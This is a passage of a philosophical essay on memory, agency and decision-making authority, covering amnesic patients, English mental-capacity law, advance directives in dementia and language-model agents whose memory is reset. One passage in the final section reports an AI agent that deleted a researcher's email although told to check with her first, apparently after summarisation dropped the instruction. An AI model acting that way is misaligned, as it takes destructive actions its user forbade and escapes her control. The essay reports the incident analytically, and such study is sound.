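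### Performance and agency

In all these problems, memory is valuable only for information that the agent needs and cannot get from its present surroundings. The agent can forget freely if the surroundings supply everything it needs to know, as the half-built bookcase does, but otherwise the loss can be enormous. Even a loss that large does not suggest that the forgetful driver has stopped being an agent, because he is still planning. He compares the rules he could follow, predicts the result of each and allows for his own forgetfulness, as a careful person with a poor memory would.

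The model could hardly settle that question, because the same equations describe an amnesic driver, a driver who is bad at telling junctions apart and a company with poor communications, and they don't determine which of these are agents. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver need not have forgotten anything. He might picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out which one he has reached. They also mention an older interpretation, by Isbell, in which the "player" is an organisation whose members share the same interests and cannot communicate well.

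An agent's payoff is a poor measure of how much of an agent it is. Numbering the junctions would triple the driver's payoff, but it would change nothing about him except what he could read from his car.

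## Decision-making capacity and authority in people with memory loss

The woman in the kitchen needed nobody's permission to shut the valve. But when she deals with a doctor, a solicitor or a bank, someone else has to judge whether her decision settles the matter. Decision authority here means the standing to settle a matter by one's own decision. Agency alone does not confer it, since a ten-year-old can make a plan and carry it out but cannot sell a house.

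### A vaccination, a treatment and a house

Memory matters differently to three kinds of authority a person may have: authority over a single decision she makes now, over a course of action that needs her repeated consent, and over her later self, whom she binds in advance.

Suppose a nurse offers the woman a vaccination. The nurse explains the benefits and risks in four minutes, the woman asks about side effects and agrees, and the nurse gives the injection. Fifteen minutes later, the woman wonders why her arm hurts. But she had all the relevant information in mind for as long as she needed it to make the decision.

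Suppose she needs a weekly infusion for six months, and each one makes her feel sick for a day. She can consent each week as well as she consented to the vaccination. But the treatment works only if she has nearly all the infusions, and she decides afresh each time. If she agrees 95% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, the chance that she agrees all 26 times is about 26%. Someone with an ordinary memory may also want to refuse on some mornings, but he remembers that he has already completed half the treatment. She also has to learn from other people how sick the last infusion made her.

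Selling her house involves the third kind of authority. In England a seller can withdraw until contracts are exchanged, after which she is bound. If she exchanges contracts at eleven and has forgotten the sale by noon, she is still bound, because the obligation does not depend on her memory. But at eleven she does need to foresee that she will have to leave the house without remembering why. The power to bind herself may be worth more to her than to most people, since she has few other ways of keeping a decision settled. It is also more dangerous for her, because if the buyer misled her, she will not remember what he said.

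### The retention test in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test of capacity that would apply to most people with memory loss in England and Wales. Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. Relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. Section 3(3) adds that someone who can retain the information only for a short period may still be able to make the decision.

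How long a person must retain information depends on the decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* state that she must retain it long enough to decide. According to the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, she must hold it long enough to use it in making "an effective decision", and notebooks, photographs and voice recorders can help her do so.

The code gives the example of Walter, who has dementia and cannot always remember his great-grandchildren's names, though he recognises them. He wants to buy each of them premium bonds, a government savings product. His solicitor assesses him and is satisfied that he can make this decision. Another example is Mr Elliott, who is 87, lives alone and often forgets to eat. His daughter suggests residential care, but concludes that he understands the risks of staying at home, has weighed them up, and can decide to stay. His forgetfulness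 is one of those risks, but it does not prevent him from deciding to accept them.

Assessors can still get this wrong when they follow the code's advice to check a person's understanding after a few minutes. The woman would pass such a check after five minutes and fail it after fifteen, although her ability to decide about the vaccination is the same both times. An assessor has to work out how long this decision takes before choosing when to check.

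Under the Act, an unwise decision also does not show incapacity. Mr Justice Cobb repeated this principle and the rule about short retention in the Court of Protection's *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor* (2025). He added that a court must ask whether the person has capacity at the time the decision needs to be made. The legal test is close to the view that agency at a time depends on what a person can foresee and choose at that time, but it requires less in one respect, because the person does not have to show that she endorses her motives.

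*Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene et al., 2021) examines how judges apply the test, using all 131 published judgments from England and Wales that gave reasons for finding that someone had or lacked capacity. It sorts 1,416 passages by the ability that the judge or expert mentioned. The table shows the share of passages about some of these abilities, including passages that found the ability intact.

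| Ability | All cases | Dementia | Acquired brain injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciating how the information applies to oneself | 41% | 41% | 44% |
| Grasping information or concepts | 20% | 15% | 26% |
| Reasoning | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Remembering facts or events needed for the decision | 14% | 30% | 13% |
| Imagining unfamiliar options, or thinking abstractly | 8% | 2% | 4% |
| Keeping to a stable preference | 2% | 2% | 1% |

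Even in the dementia cases, judges and experts referred most often to whether people saw that the facts applied to them, and second most often to memory. A man who forgets his fall can decide sensibly about going home if he believes his daughter when she reminds him of it. If he insists he never fell, reminding him will not help. The judgments may not be typical, because most disputes never reach a court and published cases tend to be serious.

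Kane and colleagues quote the passage "He had no memory of making the two LPAs" as an example of inability. LPAs are lasting powers of attorney, documents that appoint someone to decide on one's behalf. Taken alone, his forgetting is weak evidence about whether he could make them. Walter may forget buying the bonds, and the woman will certainly forget her vaccination. Forgetting would be better evidence on a different question, such as whether he can now decide to revoke the documents, since he has to know they exist to do that.

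Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Broad concepts and messy realities*, found that judges often describe memory problems as failures to understand. They recommend distinguishing the two. If someone can put the information in her own words but forgets it a minute or two later, the assessor should consider whether she can retain it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A simpler explanation may help a person who does not understand, whereas a person who forgets needs the same explanation again, or a written copy in front of her while she decides.

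The row on imagination bears on Gerrans and Kennett's claim that people decide badly if they cannot feel what a future would be like. Courts have sometimes treated difficulty picturing oneself somewhere else as a reason to doubt a person's capacity. Kane and colleagues suggest that people with this difficulty may benefit from experiencing their options directly. Before selling her house, the woman could spend an afternoon in the flat she would move to and decide while she is there. This would give her some of the feel for her future that Gerrans and Kennett's judge lacked when she chose Malaysia, though an afternoon would tell her little about living there through a winter.

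### Single acts and continuing tasks

Capacity under the Act concerns a particular decision, so a person can have it for some matters and lack it for others. 39 Essex Chambers' *A, B & C v X, Y & Z* (2012) describes a case in which Mr Justice Hedley considered whether an elderly man, X, had capacity to marry, make a will, grant a power of attorney, manage his affairs and litigate. Mental Health Law Online's *A, B and C v X, Y and Z* (2012) reports that the judge found X did not lack capacity to marry, since marriage is in essence a simple contract, and was unwilling to declare that X could not make a will. But he found that X could not manage his affairs, because this is a continuing task whose demands can be unpredictable and sometimes urgent.

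His distinction matches the one between the vaccination and the infusions. But almost any continuing task can be described as a series of single acts, and the outcome of a case can depend on which description is used. In *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM*, a woman with diabetes and a personality disorder sometimes made capable decisions about her treatment and sometimes did not. In 2019 Mr Justice Newton treated managing her diabetes as a single matter, because her diet, blood tests, insulin and hospital admissions depended on one another, and found that she lacked capacity for it.

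If a court took the same approach to the six months of infusions, the woman might lose authority over the whole treatment even though she could consent to every infusion. That would be a mistake in her case. CDM's reasoning failed at times, whereas this woman reasons equally well each week and needs only a record of what has happened so far. A nurse can give her a page listing the number of infusions completed, how sick they made her, what the doctors expect, and what she decided before. She can then consider the whole course in ten minutes. A treatment that required her to notice her own symptoms and adjust the dose between visits would be different, because a written record would reach her too late.

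Selling a house involves both single decisions, such as whether to accept £300,000 from a named buyer, and weeks of managing surveys, offers and delays. A court can split the question of capacity into narrow parts. In *Clarke, Re*, the Court of Protection judge asked a psychiatrist to assess separately whether Mrs Clarke could manage her finances in general, manage them day to day, appoint Michael Clarke to manage them, and transfer her house in Blackpool to him.

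Because capacity to make the appointment is assessed separately, the woman may be able to appoint someone to handle the sale even if she cannot manage it herself. In *Re K, Re F* (1988), the High Court held that someone who could not manage her own affairs could still validly create an enduring power of attorney, the forerunner of today's lasting powers, provided she understood what the power would do. The woman can therefore use ten minutes of good judgment to appoint her sister, who can keep track of the sale. She exercises her authority over the sale by giving it to someone who can remember how it is going. The safety of this arrangement depends on whether her sister is trustworthy.

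### American criteria and the United Nations convention

In the United States, clinicians commonly assess decision-making capacity using a model developed by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. Kane and colleagues list its four abilities as understanding information, appreciating one's own situation and its consequences, manipulating information rationally, and communicating a choice.

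This list omits retention, but the model still involves memory. In their 1988 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Appelbaum and Grisso wrote that the fourth ability includes keeping a choice stable for long enough to carry it out. They suggested that a clinician who doubts a patient can do this should repeat the question some minutes later.

A choice can be stable because the person remembers it and keeps to it, or because she reaches it again from the same facts and values. If the woman agrees to the infusion at nine o'clock and again at ten, her choice is stable in the second way, since by ten she has forgotten the first decision. The amnesic judge did the same with her rulings. For treatment this seems good enough. A clinician wants to know whether the patient will still accept the infusion when the needle is ready, and two independent decisions may be better evidence of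 that than one decision and a memory of it. Her answers may differ, though, where the considerations are evenly balanced.

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that states may not deny anyone legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills. On this reading, the English test is discriminatory. The committee also said that if nobody can find out what a person wants, even after considerable effort, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on what they judge best for her.

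Most of the practical difference disappears for the woman with ten-minute retention. The Act forbids treating her as unable to decide until people have taken all practicable steps to help her, and guidance from NICE, which advises the health service in England, counts helping people with their memory as support. Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* combines the two approaches. It lets people formally appoint someone to help them decide, but keeps a test of capacity with the same rule about short retention. It also provides that a person may lack capacity for a matter at one time and have it for the same matter at another.

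The difference matters more when the support goes beyond reminding. The *Calderdale* case concerned a 31-year-old woman with a mild intellectual disability, whom the judge, Cobb, called Stitch. Cobb took deciding for oneself to mean relying on one's own values and reasoning, without anyone else making the decision or materially contributing to it. Wheeler (2025) explains in *Fluctuating capacity* that Stitch seemed able to make some decisions only when her care workers surrounded her with support, and that the court did not accept this as capacity.

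A sheet of facts on the table leaves the reasoning to the woman, so using it should not count against her under Cobb's standard. But the helper who writes the sheet chooses which facts to include. If her brother wants her to sell and lists the cost of repairs but not the value of the land, she will reason well and still reach the conclusion he wants. Anyone can be misled by a selective summary, but most people have a chance of remembering what it left out. Article 12 requires safeguards against undue influence, and a second helper who checks the sheet would be a good safeguard for someone who forgets.

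### Signing a will one no longer remembers

In *Parker v Felgate* (1883), the court had to decide how much of an earlier decision a person must remember to complete it. Mrs Compton, a young widow with kidney disease, had told her solicitor what she wanted in her will. By the time it was ready, she was drifting in and out of a coma. Her doctor roused her by rustling the paper in front of her face and told her that it was her will. When he asked whether she wanted a woman at the bedside to sign it for her, she said yes.

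Sir James Hannen put three questions to the jury. They found that the testator did not remember her instructions and could not have understood each clause if someone had explained it to her. But they also found that she understood she was executing the will for which she had given instructions, and this was enough for the will to stand. Hannen thought that a person in her position could reason that she had told her solicitor what to do, that she trusted him to have done it, and that she accepted the document on that basis.

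Mrs Compton knew that she had made a decision but not what it was, and the decision still took legal effect. She relied on a past decision, as Ferrero describes, but through a solicitor's draft rather than her own memory.

Later courts have kept the rule but worried about its misuse. The Privy Council approved it in *Perera v Perera* (1901), but in *Battan Singh v Amirchand* (1948) it called for great caution when someone else had relayed the instructions to the solicitor and might have altered them. In *Perrins v Holland* (2010), a man with multiple sclerosis had given his instructions more than a year before he signed and had lost capacity in between. The Court of Appeal upheld the will, rejecting his son's argument that nobody can know and approve the contents of a will without having the capacity to make one. The court thought a person could approve a document as carrying out his earlier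 instructions even if he could no longer reconsider them.

The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) proposes reforms to the law of wills, on which the government has yet to decide. Withers' *Modernising wills* reports that the Commission would keep the rule. As the law firm Sinclair Gibson states it, the person must have had capacity when she gave her instructions, and the will must follow them. When she signs, she must remember having given the instructions and believe that the will reflects them.

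The woman with ten-minute retention could not meet the last condition, because on Thursday she would not remember having seen a solicitor on Monday. Mrs Compton could meet it even though she was barely conscious. But the woman does not need the rule, because she still has the capacity to make a will. She can read a short will on Thursday and approve it on its merits. She would have difficulty only if the will were so long and complicated that she forgot the first pages before reaching the last.

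### When earlier and later wishes conflict

In *Parker v Felgate*, a woman's earlier decision helped her because nothing suggested that she had changed her mind. People with dementia sometimes want the opposite of what they requested in a document they signed earlier. In *Agency, Identity and Dementia*, Glannon (2019) asks whether an advance directive keeps its ethical and legal force when the patient is no longer competent and perhaps no longer the same person.

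Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of the earlier wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches, painted the same picture again and again, and turned the pages of mystery novels in no particular order. Dworkin supposes that, years before, she had asked in writing for no treatment of any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He argues that others should respect her request, roughly as follows:

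1. We respect people's autonomy so that they can shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, even when they choose badly.
2. A person with advanced dementia can no longer do this, so her present wishes do not carry the authority of autonomy.
3. Her earlier directive does carry it, because she could shape her life when she made it.
4. What is good for her includes her "critical interests", her interests in what makes her life as a whole a good one, as well as her interest in pleasant experiences.
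5. She still has those critical interests although she has forgotten them.
6. Therefore, both respect for her and concern for her good favour following the directive.

The fifth step resembles Evers's view that a self can survive the loss of its memories. People do seem to have interests they know nothing about, since a man's life goes worse in one respect if his friends secretly despise him. The second step is more doubtful, because it assumes that someone who no longer grasps her life as a whole can no longer govern any part of it.

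Agnieszka Jaworska challenges this assumption in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argues that the core of autonomy is the capacity to value. A person who merely wants something would not mind losing the desire, but a person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. Her sense of her own worth may also depend on living up to it. She can have both attitudes without remembering her life or seeing it as a whole.

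Jaworska's examples include Dr B, an academic with Alzheimer's, whom the psychologist Steven Sabat studied. Dr B disliked the activities at his day centre, which he saw as a way to fill time, but he cared a great deal about helping with Sabat's research, which he saw as serious work. He could not have designed a study or kept track of one. Jaworska argues that if a patient can still say what matters, carers can work out what it requires and arrange it, and the patient still governs himself in the respect that counts most.

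This is persuasive about Dr B, but it gives his carers a lot of power. If he says that he wants to do serious work, they have to decide whether that means a research project or a jigsaw, and he may not remember enough to object.

In an illustrative case, a retired headteacher named Ruth signed a refusal of antibiotics and all other life-prolonging treatment at 65, to take effect once she no longer recognised her children. She is now 78 and does not recognise them. She sings in a group on Fridays and laughs often. She has just developed pneumonia, and she takes the antibiotic tablets gladly and says she wants to be well by Friday.

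On Dworkin's view, the doctors should stop the antibiotics. Jaworska would first ask whether Ruth values singing or just enjoys it. If she just enjoys it, the argument about valuing gives no reason to set the directive aside. If she thinks the group needs her and would be ashamed to let it down, she values singing, and others should give her the antibiotics she needs to continue. It seems odd that her life should depend on this distinction. A carer may not be able to tell the difference in a woman who speaks in short phrases, and a patient who loves music without thinking about its importance has just as much to lose.

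Seana Shiffrin's "Advance Directives, Beneficence, and the Permanently Demented" (2004) avoids this problem by requiring less of the patient. She argues that even someone who cannot be autonomous in Dworkin's sense has an interest in exercising her will and having some control over her experience. On this view, Ruth's willingness to take the tablets has some weight whether or not she values her singing. It is hard to say how much, because a patient with dementia also exercises her will when she tries to walk into traffic, and her carers rightly stop her.

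Jennifer Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014), challenges Dworkin's argument about what is good for Ruth. She rejects several arguments that past desires might show a contented patient would be better off dead, including one based on the idea that a life can be better for its overall shape. If she is right, nobody can withhold the antibiotics for Ruth's own sake. Someone could still withhold them out of respect for her earlier decision, since people may refuse treatment that would do them good.

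Emily Walsh's *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020) questions that earlier decision more directly. Walsh describes dementia as a transformative experience that changes a person's preferences in ways she could not have foreseen. At 65, Ruth could not know what it would be like to be the woman who sings on Fridays. Walsh argues that the new preferences are legitimate and deserve moral weight.

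Walsh's argument also has to apply when the preferences are reversed. Suppose Ruth had asked at 65 for every possible treatment, and now, frightened and confused, pushes the tablets away. Her refusal results from the same transformation, but few people would honor it and let her die of a curable infection. This suggests that much of the appeal of Walsh's conclusion in the original case comes from Ruth's happiness rather than the legitimacy of the change.

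A better way to decide about Ruth is to ask why she signed the directive. If she feared years of misery, she was wrong about what would happen, and following the directive would not serve her purpose. If she wanted to spare her children, or could not bear the thought of reaching the end of her life without knowing them, then what she wanted to prevent has happened, and Dworkin's argument is much stronger. A tick-box form will not show her reason. The card about the pipe inspection was likewise a better guide once it recorded the reasons.

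Under English law, Ruth's directive refusing life-sustaining treatment binds her doctors if it is written, signed and witnessed, applies to her situation, and states that it holds even if her life is at risk. It stops being binding if she has since done anything clearly inconsistent with its remaining her fixed decision. The Mental Capacity Act explicitly requires capacity for withdrawing a refusal, but not for inconsistent behaviour, so Ruth's pleasure in getting well may count. If the directive is not binding, her doctors must decide in her best interests, considering both her past and present wishes.

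None of this would let anyone use an old directive to override the woman with ten-minute retention, because an advance refusal takes effect only when the person lacks capacity to decide about the treatment. If she refused vaccinations before her injury but accepts one now after hearing the facts, her present decision prevails, even though she has forgotten the refusal. Someone should probably tell her about it, since she might want to know what she used to think and why.

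### What others owe a person who will forget

The code of practice advises that people with brain injuries may need to hear information several times. Repeating it usually takes only patience, but some news hurts each time. If the woman's husband has died and she asks where he is every morning, a truthful answer brings her fresh grief, and the sadness can outlast her memory of its cause, as it did in Feinstein's patients. She needs to know that he is dead when she is deciding whether to sell the house they shared, but if she asks in passing and does not press the question, a carer might reasonably talk about him without telling her that he has died.

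Asking for consent again differs from repeating information. Suppose the woman is reluctant to have an operation and would agree to it one time in five. If a doctor asks her on up to five occasions and stops as soon as she agrees, the chance of getting a yes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The doctor may not intend to manipulate her, and each conversation may be fair. Repeated asking does less harm to a patient without memory loss, because by the third request he remembers that he has already refused twice and can say so.

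A record protects her against this. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental capacity for care providers* (2026), assessing capacity means gathering evidence for as long as necessary, and the record should state which decision was at issue, what information the person received and how she received it. For someone who forgets, the record should also list her earlier answers, including refusals, and she should see it before she answers again. If she reads that she has said no four times, she may refuse more firmly or decide that her reasons were bad. Either way, she decides with something like the knowledge that other people would have from memory.

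People also make promises to her. Suppose her brother promises not to sell their mother's piano while she is in hospital, and she soon forgets. She will not be disappointed if he sells it, because she no longer expects him to keep it. But most people think a promise can still bind after the person it was made to has died and can no longer expect anything. If they are right, promises do not matter only because they create expectations, and her forgetting does not by itself free him to sell.

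In a 2008 article on promising, Shiffrin argued that a promise transfers to the other person the right to decide whether the promisor does the thing. On this view, the woman has the authority to decide whether her brother must keep his promise about the piano, and she does not give up that authority by forgetting she has it. He can ask her to release him, but he must first tell her that he promised, and if she says no, he should not ask again fifteen minutes later.

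## Agency and authority in AI systems whose memory is reset

A language model at the start of a new conversation is in some ways like the woman with ten-minute retention. It has a great deal of general information but nothing from a conversation that ended a minute ago, unless someone supplies it. Companies already let such systems book appointments, spend money and answer complaints, so the questions about her agency and authority also apply to these systems, though the answers may differ.

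### What a language model keeps and loses

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a piece of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and on its context, which is the text it is processing. Developers turn a model into what engineers call an agent by connecting it to software that passes its requests to tools, such as a calendar, and adds the results to the context.

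Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call language models stateless because the models keep no record of one exchange when the next begins. In an ordinary chat, the software resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message. Developers can also add a searchable store of notes, but, as Perrier and Bennett point out, this memory is "just another form of context". A note affects the model only if the software puts it back into the text the model receives.

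Suppose a letting agency handles repairs with an AI agent whose memory is reset after each conversation. On Monday a tenant writes that she smells gas. The agent compares sending a plumber the next day with telling her to leave and ring the gas emergency line, and chooses the second. It adds that an engineer will inspect the pipe on Thursday, and the conversation ends.

| Where the information is | What it holds here | After a reset |
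|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gas burns; what an emergency line is for | Unchanged |
| Context | The tenant's message, the options, the promise | Gone, unless someone saved it |
| Stored notes | "Inspection promised for Thursday" | Usable if the software retrieves it |

The weights give the model roughly what decades of learning gave the woman in the kitchen. Like her case, the example of a model without notes shows at most that an agent does not need to form new lasting memories.

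The forum post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) compares the context to working memory, retrieved notes to episodic memory, and further training of the weights to learning facts and skills. The second comparison seems too generous, because a retrieved note is text about an event and so is more like the woman's card than like a recollection.

Current products mostly add notes of this kind. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, updated in April 2025, describes two sorts of memory, details that ChatGPT saves and information it draws from past conversations. Users can delete saved details, switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that neither uses nor creates memories. A commenter on the forum post thought that the newer feature worked by retrieving snippets and a written description of the user, because ChatGPT either had a fact from another session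 or lacked it completely, whereas further training would probably have produced vaguer recall.

Anthropic's *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025) describes a written summary that users can read and edit, with a separate memory for each project. Anthropic also offers developers a memory tool that lets a model write files and read them in later sessions. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that clearing old material from the context improved agents' performance on an internal search test by 29%, and that adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%.

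### How far the comparison with amnesia goes

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares a model without added memory to an office worker with severe amnesia. She could follow written instructions, but she would never learn from experience which errors recur on the forms. Her supervisor would have to foresee every such problem and write it down. This part of the comparison holds well, since the model and the office worker both have plenty of knowledge and can finish a short task.

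The comparison with memory loss works less well when many copies of a model run at once. If 20 copies of the letting agency's model each promise a tenant the last free appointment on Thursday, none has forgotten anything, because none had information about the others. Their problem is closer to that of an organisation whose members cannot communicate. Perrier and Bennett add that two agents can share one model and have partly overlapping notes, which makes it unclear how many agents there are.

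Resets are also more complete than amnesia. People with amnesia can keep a mood or a habit after forgetting where it came from, whereas a reset leaves neither in the model. But the operator can save the entire context and restore it a year later, and the model will then continue from the same point, which even a person with a healthy memory cannot do. The operator therefore largely decides how much a model loses between sessions.

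Other people can also edit the information the model relies on. Someone could forge the woman's card, but they couldn't alter what she has had in mind for the past five minutes. A developer can change the model's current context, including the record of its own replies, so that it continues from a promise it never made.

Software usually selects a model's words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. A doctor can only repeat a request to a reluctant patient one conversation at a time. A user can send a request to five fresh copies of the model at once, none of which has any record of the others' refusals, and keep the answer he likes.

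### Planning within one session

There is evidence that a model can plan within a session, even though it produces text a word or part of a word at a time. In a test described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and looked at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. The model already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", before it began the second line, which it completed as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

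The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" representation, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme. These results are better evidence of planning than the first observation because they show that the representation affected what the model wrote. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The full study is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025).

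In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence rests on a few examples from one model that outsiders cannot inspect. They tested 23 openly available models. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over lines ending in each rhyme, then used the difference between the two averages to steer the model from the first rhyme towards the second. They made this change at a single point near the end of the first line. One model that would have written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The middle of the line had changed to suit the new ending. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters, small by current standards, plan in this way.

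Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. They say that a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. In their simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", the model must already have "accountant" available. The two smallest of the Qwen-3 models they studied always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Removing its "accountant" representation made it worse at this. When the models wrote couplets, however, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

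Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers intervene. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced activations at the last word of the first line and at the line break after it. In the larger models from three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But replacing those activations redirected the rhyme in only one of these models, Gemma-3-27B, and at best about 63% of the time. In the others, only replacements at the last word had much effect.

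Those other models may work like the man with the half-built bookcase, needing no stored plan because the word they have to rhyme with is still in the text. Gemma-3-27B seems to carry something more like a plan forward. The presence of the rhyme word in the text also weakens the evidence from changing activations at that word, since doing so is a little like changing the word itself. Another test by Maar and colleagues avoids this problem. They took second lines that models had written without interference, removed the last word and the whole first line, and asked the models to finish them. The models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words had been leading towards it.

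A line of verse is very short, but agents can also write longer plans in their context. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a given model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

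These figures give the time a person would need, so 16 hours does not mean that a model can remember for that long. The model may take much less time. A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* suggests that METR's tasks may happen to need little memory. If so, the results are better evidence of how much an agent can do in one stretch than of whether it could run a project for a year.

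Still, an agent that completes such tasks has to represent options, predict results and order steps. These are the first, second and fourth conditions proposed earlier as sufficient for agency. It is much less clear whether the agent values any outcome or endorses any plan. A longer memory would not settle that question, just as it would not settle it for the thermostat.

### Keeping to a goal

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure towards competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the models drifted to some degree. As the context grew longer, they became more likely to continue patterns in it, even when these conflicted with the original instruction.

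The instruction was still in the context, so this was not forgetting in the ordinary sense. Backlund and Petersson (2025) found something similar in *Vending-Bench*, a long-running simulation in which agents manage a vending-machine business. In some runs, even the better models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant activity. These failures did not clearly coincide with the context filling up, which suggests that limited memory was not the main cause. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may do better.

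When a context grows too long, software often replaces the older part with a summary. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, described an agent that began deleting her email although she had told it to check with her first. She thought summarising had removed her instruction. This is one person's account of one incident, but it illustrates how easily a summary of a long task, which naturally records what the agent has found and done, can leave out a standing instruction that has not yet affected anything.

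Storing the instruction elsewhere helps only if the software retrieves it at the right time. Perrier and Bennett (2026) note in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* that retrieval usually selects text similar to the current request, so a question about investments may not bring up the agent's safety rules. People face the same problem when a friend offers them a concert ticket and they have to remember that they have a wedding that day.

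Perrier and Bennett define two scores by dividing an agent's activity into short windows of several steps. The weak score is the share of windows in which each item that should guide the agent is active at some step. The strong score is the share in which all the items are active at the same step. Suppose the letting agent must never send anyone without the tenant's consent, and the tenant has refused a visit on Thursday. If the rule is in the context at every odd step and the refusal at every even step, each two-step window contains both, but never at the same step. The weak score is then 1 and the strong score is 0, and the letting agent might book the engineer for Thursday even though it can correctly state the rule or the refusal when asked about either.

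The argument is mathematical and does not show how often this happens. Even a strong score of 1 would not be enough, because the items might be present together at one step in each window while the agent decides at another. A model also need not use all the information available to it. Ma and Rui found information about rhymes at the line break in several models that hardly used it there.

In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) ran an agent built on GPT-4o-mini through simulated sessions with and without retrieved memories. The agent scored perfectly for persistence in both conditions, but another model rated its plans higher without the memories. Because this was a small demonstration that relied on a model's judgment, it doesn't show how memory affects agents in general. Like Anthropic's search test, though, it suggests that retrieved or leftover material can hinder an agent.

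Lasting memory could even make an agent's goals less stable. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* imagines an agent that aims to help people, concludes that some AI systems are people, and stores that conclusion. Its goal hasn't changed, but the agent now acts on it very differently. The woman in the kitchen could not durably revise a policy she had come to think mistaken, but an agent that can store its conclusions could, for better or worse. A reset would undo the revision.

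### Whether a system that forgets can be an agent

In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett argue that language-model agents are not normal agents. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can treat something as an agent only if we can pick it out from its surroundings and recognise it again, within a session and across sessions, and only if it is reasonably consistent.
2. Language models are stateless, partly random and very sensitive to wording, and they deal with the world only through text.
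3. These features make the conditions in the first step hard to meet, and adding notes and tools does not remove them.
4. Therefore, we should not assume that these systems are agents in the normal sense, and should measure how far they meet the conditions.

The recommendation to measure is sensible whatever one thinks of the rest. The first step is more doubtful, because it may confuse the existence of an agent with our ability to tell which agent we are dealing with. Evers made a similar distinction between what a person can know about herself and what makes her a self. Perrier and Bennett also say that an agent must stay the same for at least a very short time, and the letting agent could stay the same throughout Monday's conversation.

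They anticipate the objection that people vary too, and reply that a person goes on existing however anyone describes him, whereas a change in an agent's instructions can change what the agent is. The woman in the kitchen does differ in this way, because her body lasts, but the difference has little to do with memory. A model with long notes is just as open to redescription, and perhaps more so, since someone can rewrite the notes.

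In a self-published 2026 article, Kahl rejects the agency of such systems more firmly. He argues that agency arises only where a single source of evaluation has to stay coherent across mutually exclusive futures, and that planning and pursuing goals are not enough. In his view, a system that others can reset or replace, or whose standards come from outside, may optimise very well but does not set its own standards.

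Kahl's view does not obviously exclude people with amnesia. Nobody could replace the woman in the kitchen with a copy if she died in a fire, and she has to live with the future she brings about. If that is what matters for agency, switching on a model's memory would not make it an agent, because its operator could still replace it. The requirement about outside standards is harder to apply, since people also get many of their values from parents and teachers. Kahl needs to explain when values that began outside a person become that person's own. Watson faced the same difficulty with the citizens of *Brave New World*.

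Other philosophers treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven dimensions of agency: representing the environment and the available options, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from results, and doing all this with some independence. They add episodic memory only for more sophisticated agency, along with abilities such as self-reflection and communication. By their standards, a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room has agency to a low degree. A model with no notes can plan far more complicated tasks, even though it keeps nothing new from day to day and the vacuum cleaner keeps its map. So one system can have more memory than another and still be less of an agent.

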